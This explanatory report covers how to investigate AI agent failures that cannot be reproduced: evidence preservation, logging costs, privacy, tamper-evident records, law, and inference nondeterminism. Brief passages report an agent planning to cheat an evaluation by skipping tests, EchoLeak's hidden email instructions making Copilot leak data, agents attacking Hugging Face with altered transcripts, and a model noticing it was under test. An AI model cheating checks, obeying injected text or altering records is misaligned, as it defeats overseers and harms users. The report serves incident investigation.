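# Investigating AI failures that cannot be reproduced

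## What an accident investigation needs, and what an AI failure leaves behind

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or could have done so. Investigating one means establishing what the system did, why it did it and what change would prevent a repeat. The field has few settled methods. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compared reporting systems across nine safety-critical American industries and judged that incident investigation and analysis "remain immature in AI". Even the basic facts of an incident can be unreliable. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a study of cases in which AI systems did damage through software tools, had to correct 76 of 253 incident records.

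Aviation is a common model for improving investigations of AI failures. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) take from aviation and similar fields the idea of a chain of causes that runs from an organisation's practices down to an individual error. The model carries over only as far as an AI system can supply what air accident investigations rely on.

### How aviation investigators reach a finding

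International rules for investigating aircraft accidents date from 1951, when the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, adopted Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the founding treaty of civil aviation. Under the current edition, ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), investigations aim only to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. The state where the accident happened must first protect the evidence, photographing or otherwise preserving anything that might disappear. The investigator-in-charge then has unhampered access to the wreckage and the flight recorders. Where feasible, investigators visit the scene, examine the wreckage and take statements from witnesses. Their final report contains factual information (including any test results), analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations. A state that receives a recommendation has ninety days to report what action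 it is taking, or why it will take none.

The conclusions may list "causes", "contributing factors" or both. ICAO defines a contributing factor as something whose absence would have made the accident less probable or its consequences less severe. The term therefore covers conditions that only made an accident more likely, which is important for AI.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year. The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* lists the stages as fact gathering, analysis, a finding of probable cause and a long follow-up on recommendations. The stages overlap, and the agency tries to reach its finding within 12 to 24 months. A "Go Team" of specialists travels to the scene. One documents the wreckage and calculates angles of impact, another examines the engines, and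 others study the weather, air traffic control or the crew. The NTSB also includes the airline, the manufacturers and the unions in the specialists' groups. If an engine needs closer study, the engine group may go with it to a manufacturer's plant and have it taken apart.

Two recorders supply much of the timeline. One records cockpit sound, and the other must track at least 88 quantities, such as altitude, airspeed and heading, on newly built aircraft. Some units track more than 1,000, according to the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*. Both recorders are built to survive crashes that destroy the aircraft. After UPS Airlines Flight 2976 crashed, investigators recovered more than two hours of audio from charred recorders, including the final 25 seconds of the flight, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigators recover black boxes from UPS plane crash,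 detail data recovery process*.

Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 shows how investigators work with incomplete evidence. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a Boeing 737 minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Eight of the 177 people aboard suffered minor injuries, by the NTSB's count. Searchers found the plug on the ground along the flight path, but they never found the four bolts that should have stopped it from sliding upward, according to the NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*. Damage patterns indicated that the bolts had been missing before the flight, according to the news report *Bolts were missing on Boeing 737 Max 9 before midair blowout*. Fortune (2024) described a photograph, texted between Boeing employees, that showed the plug without the bolts after a repair at the factory. OPB (2025) reported that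 investigators also determined the plug had crept upward over 154 flights.

The board found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. According to the NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, nobody had documented the work on the plug, so no inspector checked it. The board made recommendations to Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration. Investigators still did not know who had put the plug back (Michigan Public, 2025), but they were still able to say that even one of the four bolts could have prevented the accident.

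So the investigators used marks on the parts they recovered to establish that four other parts had been absent. The inference is good because they could examine the fittings, and because metal deforms in much the same way every time it is under a given load. The procedure assumes that specialists can examine the parts and, in the NTSB's description of the analysis stage, "piece together a sequence of events".

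Sometimes the assumption fails. Annex 13 itself calls for causes only "if possible". AIN's *NTSB’s final reports delayed by agency’s limited resources* (2006) cited aircraft that ditch in the ocean and sink as typical cases that might never be solved. The computer fault behind a sudden dive on Qantas Flight 72 in 2008 never recurred in tests. But the NTSB has failed to determine a probable cause in only a few investigations, according to the trade magazine Business Jet Traveler.

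### Language models and agents

A language model is a program that continues text, which it processes as tokens (words or pieces of words). During training, software runs the model over an enormous body of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that came next, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. A large model has billions of weights. Later rounds of training adjust them further, towards the kinds of answer the developer wants. The weights stay fixed once training ends, so everyone who uses that version of the model gets responses from the same weights.

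The context varies from one request to the next. It consists of the instructions, conversation, documents and tool results given to the model. The model uses the context and its weights to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software around the model then draws one token, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. The software adds the chosen token to the context and repeats the process. If "Tuesday" has a probability of 70% and "Thursday" 20%, identical requests will produce "Thursday" about one time in five.

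An agent is a model that acts through software tools over many steps. When the model writes a command, such as a database search, ordinary code runs it and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. Many agents also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. Because each step builds on everything before it, one unusual token early on can change the rest of the run. A run can also have effects beyond text. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to a user's computer that made unintended changes and left the machine unusable.

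In this invented example, a hospital uses a messaging agent to handle patients' requests to reschedule operations. The agent reads the message, looks up the booking, and calls either a tool that moves bookings or a tool that cancels them. In 1 of 2,000 requests, it cancels the operation instead of moving it. The hospital receives 40,000 of these requests a month, so the agent wrongly cancels about 20 operations a month. When one of the affected patients complains, a clerk sends the same message to the agent again, and this time the agent moves the booking correctly.

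### What is left to examine

The hospital has no wreckage to examine, but its database shows a cancelled booking. If the software kept a transcript, that transcript records the run's context, chain of thought, tool calls, tool results and outputs. The model's weights are still on the provider's servers and, unlike an engine after a crash, are undamaged.

Some of these traces are much like physical ones. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examined what an agent called OpenClaw left on a computer over repeated runs. Configuration files, stored credentials and folder layouts were the same each time, but the reasoning, the order of tool use and the agent's notes to itself varied. Given the same request for a reminder, the agent might create a scheduled job or edit a file, depending on its context.

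Other evidence disappears almost at once. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, point out that the evidence closest to the event, such as the assembled context and the intermediate results of the model's computation, exists only briefly and is rarely saved by operators. The weights and training data last longer but may be the hardest to reach, because they belong to the developer. The paper gives the example of a hypothetical financial firm whose AI assistant starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm, like the invented hospital, can read its logs and prompts but cannot inspect the model. The model's provider can test whether poisoned training data played a part. An outside regulator sees only inputs and outputs, so it can have much less confidence in its conclusion about the same event.

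Access is partly a matter of law and contract. Air accident investigators have unhampered access because states agreed to grant it, and states could agree to something similar for AI. Two difficulties would remain even with full access.

### Randomness and opacity

The first is randomness, because the same request may not produce the same output again. The obvious source is the random sampling of tokens. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* adds two more for agents. The software may assemble a slightly different context each time, and outside services may return different answers. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that models on shared servers give varying results even when they always take the most likely token, because of how the hardware groups requests and rounds its arithmetic.

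Models are also opaque. An investigator who has the weights still cannot read the cause of a failure from them. No single line among the billions of numbers makes the agent cancel when it should move, and there is no worn part for an engineer to examine. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, can recover some of those computations, but they have no method yet as routine as an engine teardown.

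Unpredictability and a lack of understanding can each occur without the other, although people often assume that AI systems are unpredictable because nobody understands them. Programmers have long dealt with "flaky" software, which *Chronicle* (2026) describes as identical code that passes or fails depending on conditions such as the order in which its parts execute. Engineers can read every line of that code. Once they find that two processes are racing for the same file, they have fully explained the failure, even if nobody can predict which run will fail next.

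Some AI failures can be reproduced on demand, but this does not make them easier to explain. *Causal Agent Replay* reports that a model running one request at a time on a local machine, with a fixed seed (the number from which the computer generates its random draws), repeats itself exactly, including its failures. OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when an update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The updated model behaved this way generally, so there were many examples to study. But Ezell and colleagues recount that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which could say only that several changes to training "may have played a part" in combination.

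The hospital's failure rate of 1 in 2,000 is compatible with either difficulty. Every request may carry the same small risk, because the agent picks a tool by random sampling and "cancel" has a probability of 0.05%. But a second hospital could have the same failure rate with no randomness at all, if one message in 2,000 contained a phrase that made the agent cancel every time. A saved seed would help the first hospital reproduce its failure, while the second can already do so and needs to find out what in the message causes it.

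Opacity may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Investigators can't read a pilot's brain either, so they study the conditions around the error. The NTSB's human performance specialists look at fatigue, medication, training, workload and equipment design. Ezell and colleagues propose much the same for AI agents, including checks of the tools, instructions and information available to the agent. The comparison seems right as far as it goes, but the AI investigator has one advantage. They can put the same model in the same situation a thousand times, with no memory of earlier runs, which is impossible with a pilot. To use this advantage, the investigator has to be clear about which kind of repetition they are running.

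### Rerun, replay and resampling

The clerk did a rerun, which means sending the same request again without controlling what else may have changed. The original booking is gone from the database, the calendar has filled up, and the provider may have updated the model overnight. Even if none of that mattered, one would expect a correct result 1,999 times in 2,000, so the clerk has learned almost nothing and would be wrong to tell the patient that the fault has gone away.

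A replay repeats a recorded run with its random choices, tool results and software version held fixed. Tool results are easier to reproduce than the model's output. In *Inquest* (2026), an agent that searches code for the origin of faults, recorded tool results are identical on every replay, but the model can return different text even with the same seed. Replaying the model's recorded outputs as well can avoid this problem. *Chronicle* did this for six recorded agent failures, and each run was identical in 20 repetitions without any call to the model. The set is small, but it is enough to show that the mechanism works.

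That kind of replay is like the computer animation that the NTSB makes from flight recorder data. It shows what happened and in what order, and an engineer can use it to test whether a new safety check would have blocked the cancellation. It doesn't show how the agent chose between the two tools, because the replay reads that choice from the file. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* says of its own method that rerunning the recorded commands tests only the commands, so a proper test has a current model make the decision again.

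Resampling estimates how likely the agent was to make the choice it made. The investigator restores the exact context from just before the agent called a tool and draws many new outputs from it. Suppose the hospital does this 10,000 times for the patient who complained. If "cancel" comes up about five times, her message was ordinary and she was unlucky. If it comes up 9,000 times, something in that context all but guaranteed the failure, and the clerk's rerun must have differed from it in some way that matters. Either result gives a failure rate for that one context, meaning the probability of a defined failure per run. Neither explains the failure, but the second gives the investigator reason to look first for a cause in the context. The hospital can resample only if its software saved an exact copy of the context at the time.

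## Preserving the records of a failure

By the time a patient complains about a cancelled operation, much of the evidence the hospital needs may already be gone. The rule in digital forensics is to start by collecting the evidence that disappears fastest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt this rule to AI in a nine-step "order of volatility". It starts with the memory of the processors running the model, which may change within a single request, and ends with the training data, which can stay on a developer's servers for years. The first few items disappear before an investigator can arrive, so software has to save them while the agent is running.

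### What disappears, and how fast

While a model writes, the serving system (the hardware and software that run it) holds intermediate results in its processors' memory. Later requests soon overwrite them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call recovery after the event "largely aspirational". An investigator who has the weights and the context can usually compute the numbers again, but a healthy machine will not reproduce a fault in the original one. If no record from the serving system survives, nobody can find out whether a defective chip, or the way the hardware grouped the request with other customers' requests, made the agent choose "cancel". A log of which machine handled the request, and which other requests it processed at the same time, takes up very little space and means investigators can still investigate these possible causes.

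Tool results and retrieved documents need saving because they may no longer be available once someone changes the database or web page they came from. Without them, an investigator cannot tell whether the agent mishandled good information or acted sensibly on bad information. For example, the booking system may have told the hospital's agent that the operation could not be moved. Error messages need saving too. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case from AgentHarm, a set of tests of whether agents will carry out harmful tasks. Its error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being tested, and researchers noticed this only later. Ezell and colleagues also want developers to record the state of a tool before, during and after the agent uses it, such as the contents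 of a shopping cart.

The full context of a request is lost afterward unless the software saves it. The user's message may be a small part of that context, because the code around the model, known as scaffolding, adds the system prompt (standing instructions that users normally do not see), tool descriptions, notes from earlier sessions and sometimes a summary that replaces the older parts of a long conversation. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues recount that someone had modified its system prompt. An investigator with only the users' messages would have found nothing in them to explain the replies. Investigators also cannot resample the model's response without the full context.

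The chain of thought is text and easy to store, but some providers show their customers only a summary of it. Without the full text, the hospital has little chance of learning whether its agent misread "move" as "cancel", or understood the request and then picked the wrong tool. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent that planned in its chain of thought to cheat in an evaluation by skipping tests of its code. They also warn that written reasoning does not always match the reasoning that produced the action, so it is more useful for deciding what to check next than for establishing the cause.

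Sampling settings take up only a few bytes. When they are missing, it is usually because the operator never recorded them. Without the temperature, investigators who resample may be measuring a system that behaves differently from the one that failed. The transcript already shows which tokens the software drew, so investigators need the random seed only to check that the sampling code worked as configured or to regenerate the run exactly.

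Version records go out of date whenever a provider updates a model without changing its name. An investigator who doesn't know the exact versions of the model, scaffolding and tools cannot tell whether the failure began with an update, or whether today's tests use the system that failed. Ezell and colleagues therefore ask for a change log with each new version, covering training data, feedback, learning methods and scaffolding.

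The weights are stable for as long as the provider keeps them. If the provider deletes them when it retires a model, investigators can still read the transcript, but they can no longer resample the decision, look for its cause inside the model or test a proposed fix on the version that failed. To investigate where the behaviour came from, they would need the training data, the last item in the forensic order.

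### Deciding what to collect

Two frameworks turn this inventory into a procedure. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of a failure into three groups and identify the information that would confirm or exclude each cause.

System factors stay the same from one use of the agent to the next: its training data and feedback, training methods, system prompt and scaffolding. Contextual factors, such as an unclear task, a broken tool or a web page with malicious instructions, are specific to one occasion. The paper's example is a customer service agent that usually gives good personalized advice but gives generic advice when a limit on database requests stops it from seeing the customer's orders.

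The third group, cognitive errors, covers failures to observe, understand, decide or carry out an action. Ezell and colleagues illustrate all four with a coding assistant that has to add payments to a website. It might overlook code that already exists, fail to grasp that subscriptions involve repeat billing, build its own card form when a safer one is available, or leave out error handling. The labels describe flaws in observable behaviour and do not imply that the agent thinks like a person. A single incident can have causes in all three groups, and Ezell and colleagues treat system and contextual factors as the source of the cognitive errors.

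The information also comes in three kinds. Activity logs record every input and output of the model and of each component around it. System documentation covers versions, changes and settings, and may include access to the model itself. Tool information covers what each tool could do, what the agent requested from it and what went wrong. The paper links each item to the causes it can help identify. Chains of thought, outputs and timestamps can help identify causes in all three groups, while change logs can help identify only system factors. The paper's table of these links seems too strict in places. It links the user's prompt only to contextual factors, but investigators would also need the prompt to judge whether the agent misunderstood it.

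EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows the limits of public information. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. From the published advisories, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the scaffolding had failed to filter the email and that an attacker's text had reached the model, but not whether Copilot mistook the hidden commands for the user's own or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. A fix for the first of these problems might not prevent the second. To determine which occurred, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning, as well as documentation of Microsoft's defences before and after the patch.

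Dehghantanha and Homayoun start instead from how much access the investigator has. Their process model has four phases (collection, preservation, analysis and reporting), and they describe each one for three levels of access. In their example of the financial firm, the model's provider has full or "white-box" access, the firm has partial or "grey-box" access, and the regulator has only outside or "black-box" access.

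After the incident, the provider saves and signs the weights and training data. The firm freezes its document store and exports its logs. The regulator can keep only transcripts and the version name it was given, and later learns that the provider has already updated the model. The firm shows that a suspicious document in its store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and that its transaction checks ran as configured. The provider then traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples.

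The framework from Ezell and colleagues is more useful before an incident, when an operator is deciding what to log. The forensic model is more useful afterwards, because it ties the strength of a conclusion to the evidence behind it. With the forensic model, the hospital could report confidently that its agent called the cancellation tool, but would have to ask the provider before blaming the model's training. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe their workflow as a first scaffold, and nobody has yet evaluated it across a set of real investigations.

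### What storage costs

Text is cheap to keep. A token of English averages about four characters, so a transcript of a million tokens takes about 4 MB, roughly the size of a photograph from a phone. The computation behind it is much larger. A large model processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer passes on a list of numbers called a vector. With 80 layers, 8,192 numbers per vector and two bytes per number, one token produces

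80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes,

or about 1.3 MB. For a million tokens that comes to 1.3 TB, more than 300,000 times the size of the text. The true total is higher still, because each layer also computes other values on the way to its output.

| What to save | Size for a million-token transcript |
|---|---|
| Text | 4 MB |
| The 20 likeliest tokens at each step, with their probabilities (8 bytes per entry) | 160 MB |
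| One vector per layer for every token | 1.3 TB |
| Weights of a 70-billion-weight model, at two bytes each | 140 GB, once per model version |

If each of the hospital's 40,000 monthly requests involves 5,000 tokens, a month of text takes up about 800 MB and a month of vectors 262 TB. If storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, the hospital would pay less than two cents a month to keep that text and more than $5,000 a month to keep the vectors. The bill would grow with each month of data added.

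Careless logging can also inflate the storage that text needs. Many agents send the whole context back to the model at every step. If an agent takes 200 steps and its context grows evenly to a million tokens, a log that copies every request in full holds about 100 million tokens, or 400 MB. Saving only what each step adds avoids the repetition, as long as the software also records every point where it shortened or rewrote the context. Without those records, the log can't be used to reconstruct what the model received.

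An operator can routinely keep the text, tool results, settings, version names and perhaps the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which show how close the agent came to a different choice. The provider can keep one copy of each version's weights. Investigators can then recompute the model's internal vectors for the few runs that matter by passing the saved tokens through the saved model. Because the text is already fixed, this involves no random draws, and the results should closely match the originals, though rounding differences may prevent an exact match. Investigators can also use these records to replay the run if they can restore the software around the model.

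### Privacy and retention

A hospital agent's transcripts contain diagnoses, phone numbers and reasons for missing an appointment, and an email assistant's contain messages from people who never agreed to use it. A store of complete transcripts is an attractive target for thieves, and staff may be tempted to use it for purposes unrelated to safety. Deleting records early limits these risks. Limits on access can also apply to a developer's own staff, who may then find it harder to investigate a failure.

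People often discover failures late, which is the argument for keeping records longer. If the hospital's agent cancels an operation eight weeks ahead and the patient finds out on the day of surgery, a log kept for 30 days will have been deleted almost four weeks earlier. Investigators also need records of runs that went well. If every failed request contained a particular phrase, that is weak evidence that the phrase caused the failures until someone checks how often it appeared in requests the agent handled correctly.

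Ezell and colleagues report that, as of May 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default retention period that developers can extend when an investigation becomes necessary, with longer storage where failures are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can spend a user's money. They acknowledge that a full investigation may be impossible under a zero-retention agreement, and suggest strict limits on who can have one.

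Redaction helps when a record has to be shared, and Ezell and colleagues propose redacted logs for incident reports. But it can make the record useless for experiments. If the agent cancelled because it confused a patient's surname with the name of a procedure, replacing the surname with "[NAME]" removes the cause, and an investigator who resampled from the redacted context would not see the error.

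The hospital could therefore keep an exact original in sealed storage and circulate a redacted copy. In one design, the software encrypts each transcript with a different key, and a separate office holds the keys. Opening a transcript requires approval from two people and leaves an entry in an access log. Destroying the key has the same effect as deleting the transcript, even if old backups survive. A court order or a dishonest keyholder could still expose the contents.

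Keeping records briefly by default and placing a hold on deletion after an incident is a reasonable compromise, but a hold can't recover records that have already been deleted. Operators therefore need triggers for longer retention that work before anyone complains. The hospital could keep records of ordinary reschedulings for 30 days and of every cancellation until some weeks after the operation was originally due. It could also keep a small random sample of all requests for comparison. Once it suspects a failure, it should stop automatic deletion before anyone debates causes. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, a proposal posted to a discussion forum, reserves the first six hours for securing logs and recording versions, so that nobody's preferred explanation becomes the official one.

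### Showing that a record is complete and unaltered

Investigators need to be able to trust that nobody has altered the record. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program computes from a file. If anyone changes a single character of the file, its hash no longer matches the original one. In a hash chain, every log entry also contains the hash of the entry before it, so an edit to entry 50 creates a mismatch at entry 51. Someone who controls the whole log could hide an edit by recomputing all the later hashes, or could cut off the end of the log. The operator can guard against both by sending the latest hash to an outside party at regular intervals. The outside party learns nothing of substance from the hash about any patients whose data is in the log. The operator can also delete private text without breaking the chain, as long as the hashes stay.

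Dehghantanha and Homayoun add digital signatures, which show who vouched for a file, and a chain of custody, which lists everyone who handled it. They propose that providers hash and sign weights and datasets, and that firms deploying a model attach hashes and timestamps to the logs they export.

None of this proves that the log was accurate or complete in the first place. A hash protects an entry only after it has been hashed, so the logging software has to run where the agent cannot reach it. Investigators of the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI agents attacked a platform for sharing AI models, had to deal with altered and missing transcripts.

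An investigator can check for gaps by comparing the transcripts with records that other systems made independently. If the hospital's database shows 20 cancellations from the agent's account and the transcripts contain 19, one is missing. The investigator can also compare the transcripts with the number of tokens on the provider's bill. Cleaning the data can also create gaps. In their worked example, Dubois and colleagues remove empty and incomplete runs before they analyse an agent's performance. That makes sense for measuring ability, but an incident investigator should keep those runs, since an agent may do its damage just before it crashes.

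The hardest thing to prove is which model produced an output. An outside investigator can normally rely only on what the provider says. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", which they describe as a missing capability. It would provide a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the exact model, configuration, document store and serving conditions behind it.

### What the law requires in late 2026

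The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to log. Article 12 requires "high-risk" AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in enough detail to trace how the system functioned. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide these systems and the organisations that deploy them to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The high-risk category covers listed uses, such as recruitment, and safety components of certain regulated products, so a hospital's booking agent may fall outside it.

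These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, partly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were delayed. The standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and published their first standard for the Act only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will be exempt until their designs change significantly, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

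The position on serious incidents is less clear. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report them to the authorities. Until a provider has done so, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is the closest the Act comes to protecting a crash site. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* says the article applies from 2 August 2026, and the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not list it among the delayed parts. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are delayed until December 2027 at the earliest, so it is uncertain whether anyone has to report incidents under Article 73 before then. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* announced guidance on definitions and on how the duty fits with other laws. In August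 2026 Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed the guidance as a draft.

A separate part of the Act has applied since August 2025 to companies that make general-purpose models, and those with the most capable models must report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), sets out the details. Companies that sign the code must report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks and deliver a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must describe the chain of events and the root cause, and keep all related documentation for at least five years.

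The 2026 amendments also gave the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a power much like a legal hold. When the same company develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the Office can in most cases order that company to keep any data the Office considers necessary to assess compliance. The order cannot recover context the company never saved. A firm that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model is responsible for that system's compliance but depends on the model's maker for much of the technical information, as Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*.

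In the United States, the state laws deal mainly with reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Whether a failure must be reported depends largely on what counts as an incident. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of 18 September 2026, notes that California officials judged that the Hugging Face break-in fell below their threshold, while OpenAI notified the European authorities. Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) argues that the break-in was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be.

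GovAI recommends that lawmakers specify what data the developers of advanced models must preserve, extend reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, and require independent investigations of the most serious cases. The data recommendation addresses a weakness that Ezell and colleagues had already seen in a draft of the European code, which asked for a root cause analysis without describing the information it should be based on. A duty to keep "documentation" or "logs" lets developers largely decide what to record. A developer that stored five years of timestamps and token counts but deleted every context after a day could hand over a large archive from which nobody could reconstruct any of the model's decisions.

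## Replaying a run, and why a simple rerun differs

Once the hospital has saved the context, settings and version names, it can try to make its agent repeat the cancellation. The obvious way is to send the same context back to the same model with the same temperature and random seed. This often fails because the seed fixes the random draw but not the probabilities used in that draw.

### How the software picks a token

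At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next. The software turns these scores into probabilities with the formula

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T),

where z_i is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum covers every token in the model's vocabulary. A lower temperature widens the gaps between the scores, so the leading token gets a larger share. Suppose the hospital's agent is about to name a tool, and only three tokens have a realistic chance: "move", "ask" (to send the patient a question) and "cancel".

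| Token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| move | 10 | 98.15% | 99.97% |
| ask | 6 | 1.80% | 0.03% |
| cancel | 2.4 | 0.049% | 0.000025% |

At a temperature of 1, "cancel" comes up about once in 2,000 requests. At 0.5 it comes up about once in 4 million, or about once in eight years at this hospital. An investigator who tested the agent at the wrong temperature could easily conclude that the patient was mistaken. At zero the formula no longer works, so the software takes the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding.

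One way to draw a token is to lay the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and pick the token whose stretch contains a random number, which the seed determines. At a temperature of 1, "move" covers the stretch up to 0.981531, "ask" continues to 0.999509, and "cancel" covers the rest. If the number is 0.999510, the agent cancels. But if a tiny difference in the calculation lowers the score of "cancel" from 2.40 to 2.39, its stretch begins at 0.999514, and the same number picks "ask".

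A saved seed makes random sampling repeatable only if the probabilities are also identical. A slight difference in the probabilities can change the result of a draw that falls close to the boundary between two outcomes. Few draws fall that close, but a long run contains many thousands of draws, so some may.

### Why the probabilities change

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A model's scores come from very long sums, so a different order can change their last digits.

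*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by Horace He and his colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes the differences between runs to batch size. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software splits up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. The size depends on how busy the service is. The server would produce the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests, but no single user controls what everyone else sends. Engineers often blamed the graphics chips (GPUs) that run most models, because a GPU does many additions at once and its parts may finish in an unpredictable order. The paper rejects that explanation, reporting that a GPU that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times gets exactly the same result every time.

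The researchers asked a Qwen model with 235 billion weights to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

A failure can therefore be rare even at temperature zero. If the hospital's agent chose between "move" and "cancel" on a near-tie like this one, it might cancel only when the server was unusually busy. An investigator who tested it on a quiet evening might never see the failure.

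He and his colleagues then rewrote the three operations that involve long sums so that each request's numbers are always added in the same order, whatever the batch size. With these "batch-invariant" operations, all 1,000 answers were identical, but producing them was slower. On a smaller model, a standard server produced 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds. The deterministic version, which the team had made little effort to optimise, took 55 seconds, or 42 after they improved one component.

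Keeping more digits in each number also makes reruns differ less. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With BF16, a common 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and its answer length had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, both standard deviations fell to zero on that test.

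Yuan and colleagues also looked at the point where two runs split. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" was narrowly ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%. They attributed the changing order of additions to the timing of parallel threads, an explanation that Thinking Machines Lab later rejected. Their measurements hold either way, because they varied the batch size and hardware directly.

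An investigator also has to use the same number format as the original run. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a method that takes little compute and narrows the gap between formats but does not guarantee identical outputs.

### Deterministic serving in 2026

Batch-invariant operations soon reached the two main open-source engines for serving language models, vLLM and SGLang. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode later the same month. In late 2026, the documentation page *Batch Invariance* still labelled vLLM's equivalent as beta. Operators can turn it on with one setting. It works on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips, and the developers have tested it on several dozen models.

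Under ordinary serving, a model's output can still change with server load. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to a Qwen model on SGLang at three levels of load, using greedy decoding. The wording changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. The engines' deterministic modes removed such differences but took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as normal serving. On a shared server, deterministic requests can also slow other customers' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) found that one such request could cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%.

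The slowdown from making serving deterministic is shrinking. Xin and colleagues' system keeps most of the engine's fast routines and holds constant only the few values through which the batch affects which routine is chosen. It took 4–17% longer than normal serving. *BlockLock* (2026) and *CoRun* (2026) control the shape of the batch instead. In its tests, *BlockLock* increased response time by 5.4–6.9%, while vLLM's deterministic mode more than doubled it.

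The larger problem for investigators may be that batch-invariant modes do not work on every model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the raw scores from vLLM and SGLang bit by bit. They varied the batch size and three other things a server may change, such as whether it processes a prompt all at once or in pieces. On a Llama model, vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched in every comparison, and so did SGLang's in one of two configurations. On a Gemma model, all four configurations produced mismatches in every category. vLLM does not list that Gemma model among those it has tested, so an operator should check the list, and ideally run the comparison, before relying on the mode.

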